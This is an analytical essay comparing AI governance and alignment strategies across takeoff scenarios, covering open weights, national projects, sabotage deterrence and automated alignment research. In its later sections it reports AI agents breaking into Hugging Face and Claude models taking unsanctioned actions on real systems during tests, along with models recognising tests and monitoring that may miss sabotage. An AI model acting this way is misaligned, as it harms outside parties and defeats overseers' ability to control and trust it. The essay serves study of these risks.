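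Releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one. The company has to build user interfaces and filters for dangerous requests, set up secure arrangements with cloud companies, and get legal review. It also has to train the model in things that customers want but AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides. Patel also expects AI to start doing some office jobs from end to end within a year or two. Each release might then cause a public or political reaction that internal research would avoid. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

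The trend so far doesn't clearly support this. According to Redwood Research's essay, companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them because of competition, which is strong while the leading companies are only weeks apart. Patel's argument is stronger for a leader with no close rival, or for a group of leaders that have all stopped releasing their best models. So the second test case, in which one actor gradually pulls ahead, could turn into a secret race even though today's market encourages quick releases.

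A wider gap would also change how progress looks from outside. If laboratories keep releasing models at the same intervals while their research speeds up, each release will be a bigger jump than the last. A government that watches only public models might see a discontinuity even though progress inside the laboratories had been smooth.

The main argument for withholding a model is that the public includes people who want to do harm. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request for help with a biological weapon may eventually get past the safeguards, and with millions of users even a very low failure rate is dangerous. A company that limits a model to its own staff has far fewer users and knows who they are.

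Patel replies that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping a user make a weapon, they probably can't catch it corrupting the next model's training data. This is a strong reply to a company that distrusts its own model or monitoring. It is weaker when the only danger comes from users, because a model that obeys every instruction could be fairly safe among trusted staff but disastrous if released to the public. Patel therefore overstates the case by treating the problems of public release as a subset of those a laboratory has to solve anyway.

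Patel accepts that companies need time to build safeguards, and would let public models refuse to do frontier AI research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a company should be free to use a model for its own research while nobody outside the company has access to it. Patel's proposed rule would tie internal use to outside access.

A limited release, like the one for Mythos, gives some defenders a head start and keeps the model from most attackers, but the developer decides which defenders benefit. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on Anthropic's first list, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could get access too.

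### Restricting open weights

The best argument for restricting open weights is that a developer cannot fix or withdraw a model after publishing its weights. When nobody yet knows how dangerous a new ability is, waiting a few months does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake.

A restriction can at best delay the spread of an ability, because other developers will eventually reach it. Its value depends on how people use the extra time. The policy researcher Helen Toner has suggested treating the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as a buffer in which society can adapt. For hacking, this could mean using the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with open-weight models. For biological weapons, it could mean better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

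Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the slowest step in the defense. Researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Shipping updates sooner would help here, but better tools for finding flaws wouldn't have, since the developers had already found and fixed them. Six months is enough time to speed up a browser's updates, but it may not be enough for hospital equipment, and it is certainly too short to replace a power grid's control systems.

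A restriction on open weights works best when one country has all the leading developers, and is much weaker in a hybrid where closed models lead in one country and open-weight models come from another. If the United States alone had banned open weights in autumn 2026, the ban would have stopped Amazon Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger. Dangerous abilities would have spread on the same schedule, and American users would have had to choose between closed models and Chinese ones. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

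Supporters of restrictions can reply that China has its own reasons to limit the most dangerous abilities. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, citing critical infrastructure and core government systems as reasons. An agreement limited to a few dangerous abilities is therefore more plausible than a general ban on open weights. However, Moonshot's results suggest that filtering the training data alone would not be enough to carry out such an agreement.

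Toner's idea holds up better than a ban in this hybrid because it doesn't depend on stopping the spread. But defenders need to know when the buffer begins. If a dangerous ability first appears in an unreleased model and the developer tells nobody, defenders lose months they could have used to prepare. Faster research might also let open-weight models gain the next dangerous ability before defenders have dealt with the last one.

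### Publishing weights to spread power

Open weights already help people whom large companies serve poorly. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who use a phone with no signal to diagnose disease in cassava plants. Open models are also cheaper. In September, the best one was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price.

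The political argument for open models is that they make users less dependent on developers. A company or government that runs its own copy doesn't need a developer's permission, and can't lose the model because the developer changes its terms or falls out with its government. If everyone has a model nearly as good as the best one, a single actor will also find it much harder to use AI to dominate the rest. This is the strongest reason to publish weights even at some risk of misuse, because a concentration of power could be as irreversible as the release of a dangerous model.

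The argument holds only if followers stay close to the frontier and have their own computing power. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes about 20 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a medium-sized company can afford but a household can't. If a leading laboratory has a hundred times as many chips as a follower, it can run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model for research, and open weights then mainly benefit whoever already owns large data centers.

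Fast research inside closed laboratories weakens the argument further. Open models now lag closed ones by a few months and are still good enough for most purposes. If research moved ten times faster, the same lag would amount to years of progress at today's pace. Interconnects AI describes a milder form of this happening already, in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models are always catching up.

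Defenders of open weights can answer that open models are useful even when they trail the best closed ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, presents open models as a complement to strong closed ones and expects businesses to adapt the open models to their own work. Open models also limit what closed developers can charge, since customers will pay extra only for what a closed model does better than a free one. This limit on prices protects buyers well as long as the gap is small. It does much less to restrain a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research or political influence, because the laboratory isn't trying to sell that model.

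Using the lag to prepare defenses and relying on open models to check the leader can both fail at once. An open model becomes dangerous once it can do a particular harmful thing, such as breaking into a hospital's network, however good the best closed model is by then. But its value as a check on the leader depends on how it compares with the leader's model. If research speeds up and open models stay three months behind public closed models, they will gain each dangerous ability three months after those models do, while falling further behind in overall ability. Defenders would have little time to prepare, and the leader would still face no serious competition from open models.

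Better closed models could offset part of the danger if defenders used them quickly enough. Extra computing power for universities, small companies and poorer countries would let more people benefit from the available open models, but it wouldn't close the gap between those models and more capable unreleased ones.

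## Governance strategies built for one scenario

Rules on open weights usually belong to a larger plan for who should develop advanced AI and how fast. Much of the governance debate concerns five such plans: one's own country wins the race, developers cooperate on defensive technology, societies adapt as AI spreads, governments halt frontier development, or rival states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Each plan suits a particular scenario, and a hybrid outcome can remove the conditions it relies on.

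### A national project that seeks a decisive lead

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this as a sign that many Americans already believe a race is under way. Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning it. Supporters reason that whoever first builds far superhuman AI could dominate everyone else. Since they don't expect rivals to agree to stop, they want a democracy to build it first.

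The US government has adopted the aim but has not set up the project. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general, and intends to win it. But private companies still build the leading models, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke in favor of working with them instead of regulating them.

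In a full national project, the government would bring the leading developers, their chips and their researchers into one guarded program, perhaps with allies. The program would keep its best models secret and use export controls, or even cyberattacks, to hold rivals back. It would use its lead to work on alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) and on defenses against weapons that AI might help others build. This strategy assumes a fast takeoff, because a lead of a few months matters little unless a great deal happens in that time. It also assumes that the program's models stay secret and that no rival is close behind.

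*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things such a project has to get right. It must keep its lead, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If each had a 90% chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance of all seven going well would be about 48%. But they affect one another. A longer lead, for example, would leave more time for alignment but also frighten rivals more.

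Other governments may be frightened even if the leader means no harm. They might fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to end their country's survival as a state. This fear can affect their decisions even while nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could each believe they would win a war. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project could start a race that isn't happening yet.

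The strategy of seeking a monopoly on powerful AI fails first in the fourth test case, where closed models lead and open models follow. A monopoly project loses its purpose if rivals have the same abilities within months. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one.

Defenders can reply that today's followers benefit from the leaders' openness. A secret project would sell no access to its models, so nobody could train cheaper models on their answers. They can add that the faster research runs, the more progress a short lead represents. This reply is good for anything the project can do in software, such as breaking into a rival's networks, but much weaker for military hardware. If the leader's AI designed a reliable missile defense that took three years to build, followers six months behind would reach the same level of AI two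 and a half years before it was finished. That would give them time to copy the design or find a way around it.

### Cooperative development with defensive technology

A second group expects dangerous abilities to spread eventually and wants defenses to spread first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this approach defensive acceleration and would leave most of the work to private developers. The researcher Carl Shulman puts more weight on AI that helps governments make better decisions and checks those in power. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines a careful developer building protective systems for the government and taking over economic roles that dangerous AIs might otherwise fill.

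In all these versions, several responsible developers stay ahead of irresponsible ones and use their lead to improve computer security, detect new diseases and give negotiators trustworthy forecasts. No single developer needs to dominate. Governments may still have to regulate the developers, especially if alignment is moderately difficult, because one careless company could undo the others' work. The plan assumes a gradual takeoff, several comparable developers willing to cooperate, and a useful delay before everyone else catches up.

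A strategy that relies on inventing defenses fails in the first test case, fast research with slow adoption, because a defense protects nobody until people install it. Suppose a power company needs two years to put a new security system into service. At the old pace of research, the system is two years of progress out of date when it starts working. If research runs ten times faster, it is out of date by what used to be twenty years of progress. Attackers have less of this problem, because a small criminal group needs no procurement process and can change its methods in a day.

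Supporters can answer that some defenses, such as browser updates and the screening of DNA orders, depend on a few companies rather than on slow institutions. AI can also help test and install the defenses it designs. The strategy would then remain useful in some fields after it had failed in others. Barnett and Scher are still pessimistic, because they think some technologies, biotechnology above all, are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. For those technologies, a few extra months would help only if defenders already had the factories and stockpiles to make use of the time.

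Cooperation among developers is also fragile when their abilities diverge. If research speeds up faster than advances spread, the gaps between companies or countries grow, and the leader has less reason to keep sharing. A cooperative program in which all the leading companies are American could then become a national project without anyone deciding that it should.

### Gradual adaptation and resilience

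The best-known statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They objected to treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent being. A "normal" technology in their sense can still be important, and they counted electricity and the internet as examples.

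In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a time of rapid capability gains and announce STABL, a research organization that will work on it. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than limits on its capabilities will.

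This puts Kapoor and colleagues at odds with two groups. One believes that superintelligence will overcome every organizational and legal obstacle, so that a century of progress could fit into a few years. Many AI chief executives talk this way. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief and therefore see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. The other group treats today's professions, organizations and laws as fixed and tries to fit AI to them. Its members are good at finding the obstacles that limit AI's impact. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't think preserving the status quo should be a goal in itself. As an example, they mention people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

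In medicine, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Skeptics answer that even if AI discovers drugs faster, testing them in people will still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree that testing is the obstacle, but go on to ask how trials could become faster, for example by replacing some of them with computer simulations, and how the agencies that approve drugs would have to change.

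Kapoor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to risk. Institutions provide stability during rapid change, but they need serious reform to keep working. Since Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands, or on alignment alone. They favor many kinds of defense and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected, to become central. A resilient society can absorb an attack or a failure and recover.

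In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than the ability to guard against its risks is growing. This supports the call for resilience but complicates the expectation of slow change, because a utility can apparently start to depend on AI well before it has learned to manage without it.

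Adaptation assumes that AI's effects arrive gradually, however fast capabilities grow, and it works best if power stays spread out. Open weights are less of a problem for it than for the other four strategies. It fails soonest in the first test case, if the decisive change happens inside a laboratory before the public sees it. Institutions that slow down a product do little to slow research inside a company, and by the time they had something to adapt to, that company or its AI might already be too powerful for them.

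Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI research has bottlenecks of its own. They take self-improvement seriously but object that most tests of it use tasks on which success is easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat these tests regularly as models improve, partly to get early warning.

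The reply gives a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory by itself. It is less reassuring about a laboratory where people choose the problems and AI speeds up the rest, as at Anthropic today. It also addresses how likely the first test case is, not what to do if it happens. A test that showed AI doing open-ended research well would be a useful warning, but stronger hospitals and power grids would not slow the laboratory down, so someone who holds this position would then need another strategy.

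### An international halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. Governments would later use it to halt frontier AI everywhere, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely.

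Other supporters want something more limited. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, advocates a treaty that would pause development only once AI reached specified dangerous abilities. Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the risk of extinction should still want an Off Switch, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism and dangerous instability between states.

Enforcement would depend mainly on chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and come from few suppliers. Inspectors could count them, check what they were running and limit the size of training runs. So the plan assumes that there are few frontier developers and that at least the most dangerous models have closed weights. Its assumptions about speed conflict, because people want a halt most if takeoff is fast, but only a slow takeoff would leave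 time to negotiate one.

Whether governments would sign a moratorium is a separate problem. If AI carries even a few percent risk of extinction, nearly every government would be better off if all of them stopped developing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium. But each government wants to stop only if the others do, so it needs a way to check that they have, through inspections that don't reveal military or commercial secrets.

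In the fourth test case, open followers, a halt is the first strategy to fail because anyone with published weights and enough chips is another actor inspectors have to check. Better algorithms make this worse. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of small data centers instead of a few dozen large ones.

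Supporters would answer that a halt only has to prevent much stronger models, not recall old ones, and that those stronger models would still need large numbers of new chips. A halt would also slow the search for better algorithms, so the threefold annual gain would shrink. This works if governments act before open-weight models become dangerous enough to matter and if research on algorithms does slow, but it fails if governments wait for an unmistakable warning sign in a frontier model and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears a few months later.

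A failed halt could do more damage than no halt at all. If careful developers obeyed it while careless ones moved their work to a country that hadn't signed, the careful developers would lose the lead that cooperative development depends on. A Western national project would lose its lead too.

### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a strategy for preventing a race to dominance, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this strategy, each great power watches the other's AI projects. If one seems to be making a bid for dominance, the other disrupts it, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if those aren't enough, with physical attacks on data centers. Because each side expects this, neither makes the attempt.

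Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this would arise by itself, because no great power would let a rival gain total control without responding. To make it less dangerous, they want governments to discuss which activities would provoke a response, agree on steps between a warning and an attack, build data centers far from cities, and open their projects to inspection.

The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, and MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a simple formula why punishment alone would not stop an AI race. Let V be what a country gains from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if the enemy can still retaliate, and I the cost of acting.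 Striking pays only if V is larger than this threshold:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With π at 0.5 and I at 10, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120 when D is 100, or more than 1,020 when D is 1,000. Greater destruction therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In the corresponding model of an AI race, a country that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe. The expected damage counts equally against racing and waiting, so however large it is, it gives neither side a reason to wait.

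That result depends on a country being unable to affect what its rival does. Sabotage would give it a way to do so, so the formula is an argument against relying on fear, not against MAIM itself.

MAIM's critics mostly doubt that governments could see the danger and respond in time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, compares the proposal with the established conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and finds that it doesn't yet meet them. Abecassis also argued that AI research without human involvement could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react.

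Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centers, but new algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because good ideas had made up for a shortage of hardware. A state might mistake a national cloud computing program for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss a new kind of model until it is too late. Each side would also have a reason to strike first, because it would know that the other might strike out of fear.

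This makes the first test case the most dangerous one for MAIM. If research speeds up through software, as it apparently has at Anthropic, there may be no visible change for a satellite to photograph.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to disrupt a project. They do specify a red line (a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help), but they deny that red lines must be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. If a government misjudges the line, rivals can warn it with small acts of sabotage before attempting larger ones. They think any race to superintelligence would risk strikes caused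 by fear or poor information, with or without MAIM.

Months would be enough time for a cyberattack on a known target, but knowing when to launch it is harder. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could not measure the company's pace of research precisely, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The red line may also not be sharp. The share of a company's research that AI completes with little supervision could pass 50% and then 90% without an obvious change on any particular day.

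Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a country that stops its own project loses as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope its project survives. This is convincing if the only choices are to race or to give up AI, but less so if rivals attack only fully automated research, because a country that holds back can then still develop ordinary AI, which is valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of attack to slow a country determined to race, because it would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research.

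MAIM also depends on AI projects keeping their security within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher point out that projects must be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, yet open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage them. A company that secured its project against rival states, as almost everyone recommends, could make the balance between states less stable.

### Two comparisons of the strategies

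Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI policy, compared three of these strategies in 2024 under the names Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. It rated the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, existing methods such as training on human feedback are enough. Levels 4 to 7 need methods that are still experimental. At 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. The other variable was the number of years until transformative AI arrives. Simplified, the results look like this:

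| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage | Either of the two | Cooperative development |
| Very hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, mainly if under ten years | Cooperative development |

When there is very little time, cooperation fails because the incentive to race is too strong. If alignment is nearly impossible, it doesn't matter who wins the race, so only a moratorium helps. If there are decades left, new alignment methods can be developed and international relations can improve, even if alignment is extremely hard. On extremely short timelines, a moratorium becomes more attractive even if alignment is easy, because the world would have no time to prepare for misuse.

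The comparison assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no initial preference among them. But Convergence Analysis considered cooperation the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. It also discussed switching strategies, and warned that an early race for advantage could destroy the trust a later moratorium would need.

A single figure for the time remaining hides the most important feature of the first test case, which is that AI could automate research long before it automates the whole economy. Some forecasters expect AI to replace human researchers within about a year, while others put the full automation of labor many decades away. If both are right, the same world belongs in the table's first column for research and its last column for the economy. The recommended strategy would then be racing or a moratorium for research, but cooperation for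 the economy. The difficulty of alignment may also vary, since methods that work on today's models could fail on models that are far better at AI research.

Barnett and Scher sort futures by how governments respond, into four scenarios. Besides the halt, the national project and the threat of sabotage, they include "Light-Touch", in which private companies continue much as they do today with little regulation. These are their own ratings of the risks:

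| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They consider every scenario except the first, the halt, unacceptably dangerous. They also don't believe Light-Touch can last, since governments will step in once AI matters enough for military and economic power. They concede that the halt is hard to bring about, delays AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

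The ratings are less reliable when scenarios mix. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project because the government would keep its models closed. But if foreign developers publish the weights of similar models a few months later, the world faces the dangers of a race and of wide access together. A national project would also be the most likely target of sabotage, so those two scenarios could easily occur at once. The United States already combines two scenarios, since its officials speak of a national race while the government regulates the companies running it only lightly. Barnett and Scher describe how one scenario might lead to another and say many more connections are possible, but they rate each scenario separately.

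### The five strategies in the four test cases

The table gives a judgment for each strategy in each test case. "Breaks first" marks the case in which a strategy loses a condition it needs.

| Strategy | 1. Fast research, slow adoption | 2. Gradual progress, one winner | 3. Many rivals, shared foundations | 4. Closed leaders, open followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Fits best: a short lead is worth years of progress, though weapons still take time to build | Uncertain: the project may win, but so may a company or a rival state | Mixed: control of chips holds rivals back, but a cut in supply stops the project too | Breaks first: rivals have the same abilities within months |
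| Cooperative development | Breaks first: defenses are out of date before institutions install them | Weak: the leader eventually has no need to cooperate | Mixed: one repair can protect many products, but defenses built on one model share its flaws | Depends on the delay: months are enough for software updates but not for power grids |
| Gradual adaptation | Breaks first: the decisive change may happen inside a laboratory | Weak: no shock prompts institutions to limit the winner | Good: backup suppliers and manual procedures limit a shared failure | Fairly good: it already expects dangerous abilities to spread, but defenses may come late |
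| International halt | Good only if ready in advance: there are few laboratories to inspect but little time to negotiate | Mixed: there is time to negotiate but no alarm to bring governments together | Good: inspectors can watch a few chip suppliers | Breaks first: nobody can recall the weights, and there are too many developers to check |
| Threat of sabotage | Breaks first: software progress is fast and hard to see from outside | Weak: no single step clearly justifies an attack | Mixed: a shared supplier is an easy target, but losing it hurts the attacker as well | Weak: an attack on the leader leaves the followers and all published copies untouched |

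## Alignment strategies built for one takeoff speed

Most of the governance plans depend on someone solving alignment in the extra time they provide. Technical alignment work also depends on assumptions about takeoff speed. Much of it follows one of four strategies, each suited to some takeoffs and poorly suited to others.

| Bet | Speed it assumes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment in theory before powerful systems exist | Any speed, as long as the takeoff starts late | The theory fits the systems people actually build |
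| Find failures in current models and fix them as they appear | Slow and continuous | Failures are visible, early, and similar to those of later models |
| Use AI to do the alignment research | Moderate, with months or years between useful AI and uncontrollable AI | People can trust the AI before they depend on it |
| Make one leading system safe | Fast enough for the leader to stay ahead | That system matters far more than all the others |

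### Theory before powerful systems

The oldest strategy is to try to work out mathematically what would make a much smarter system keep pursuing the goals people give it. MIRI, which now argues for a halt, worked on such questions for most of its history, including how to design an agent that doesn't resist being switched off. If a takeoff lasts only hours, this may be the only strategy that can succeed, because nobody will have time to correct a mistake.

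Its main weakness is that a research program that needs decades will finish too late if AI replaces human researchers in 2027, whether the rest of the takeoff lasts days or years. The theory may also not fit today's models. They acquire their behavior through training, so a theorem about an idealized agent may not help engineers decide what to change.

Fast research could partly rescue this bet, because AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from many agents working together, as Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together*. AI might solve the alignment problem in months if researchers could state it that precisely, but stating it is the hard part. If the definition of "safe" were flawed, an AI could produce a valid proof of the wrong thing, and no proof checker would detect the mistake.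 In a short takeoff, theorists would therefore probably do more good by working on definitions than on proofs.

### Learning from failures

Developers who make the second bet test a model, look for cases where it deceives people or exceeds its instructions, change the training, and test again. Air travel became safe in a similar way, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the causes.

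This approach needs several rounds of correction. Suppose a failure is harmless in today's model but would be catastrophic in a model that is G years of progress ahead, measured at the old pace. If research runs a times as fast as before and each round of finding and fixing a failure takes c years, the number of rounds available is:

N = G / (a · c)

With G at three years, the results are:

| Pace of research | Rounds if each takes six months | Rounds if each takes three months |
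|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 | 12 |
| 2x | 3 | 6 |
| 10x | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If AI progress is ten times faster, the dangerous model arrives before the developer has finished one six-month round of safety work. AI can shorten the rounds too, and if it speeds up safety work as much as everything else, the developer still gets six rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends on the ratio of the two speedups. Safety work will probably speed up less, because part of each round is spent waiting to see how a model behaves in real use.

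Outsiders can't tell from public releases how many rounds are left. If a company keeps its strongest models for its own research, academics will study the failures of models several generations behind the ones that matter most. METR (2026) concluded that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes on sale.

### The 2026 incidents as warnings

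In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Claude models also entered or affected real systems during tests. These incidents gave developers failures to learn from before any had caused a catastrophe. How useful they were as warnings depends on how quickly developers noticed and understood them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a configuration error gave Claude internet access during tests that were supposed to be offline. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August or later, after noticing that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked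 relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Nobody therefore read the evidence of the January failure for at least six months, so it gave no warning. During that time Anthropic announced Mythos and released Claude Fable 5. METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had doubled, so those six months would have brought as much progress as a year did before.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the behavior. For a failure that occurred once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 23,000 runs to have the same chance,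 and a model with millions of users would still produce it often.

Developers can also notice a failure early without fixing it in time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both alignment problems in reports on earlier models. The early failures resembled the later ones, as this bet requires, but the company had not removed them by the time stronger models acted on real systems.

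People can also disagree about what a failure means. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they then broke into what they found there.

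The incidents did change behavior. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. If that is right, a year without a severe incident at one company is weak evidence that its methods work.

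### A release that OpenAI delayed

Learning from failures also requires a company to hold a model back while it investigates a possible problem. In the same week in August, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI delayed a model release and cited a safety review. This suggests that a developer will sometimes give up time for safety, even when its rivals are only weeks behind. But a review can delay a release without finding anything wrong, so the delay alone is not evidence that testing caught a failure.

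A laboratory could also withhold a model from customers but still let it write code or run experiments internally, where deception might do more lasting damage. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model passes a safety review because its aims are good or because it has become good at passing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe concerns that GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor for misaligned behavior.

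### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claims

Developers also use the record of earlier models to argue that new ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model. The report argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely in these two. Another central claim is that the models probably can't get around the company's oversight unnoticed, which matters because the absence of observed sabotage would prove little if they could.

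The argument from earlier models assumes continuous progress. Anthropic acknowledges this in the report's limitations, noting that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. It also notes there that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic's estimate of the risk has risen. In October 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. It also says Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its chemical and biological misuse filters for eleven months.

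In October 2026, METR staff assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

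Limited capability is a good reason to consider a model safe, but it stops applying as models improve, and sooner when research is fast. An argument based on good alignment might still apply to the next model. This difference is more urgent because METR separately found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for research acceleration.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

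OpenAI formally adopted the third bet in 2023, when it announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The plan is attractive because few people are experts on alignment, whereas a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a good model. People would need to align only systems slightly more capable than those they already trust. Those systems would then help align the next ones, and so on. In principle, alignment research could speed up along with everything else.

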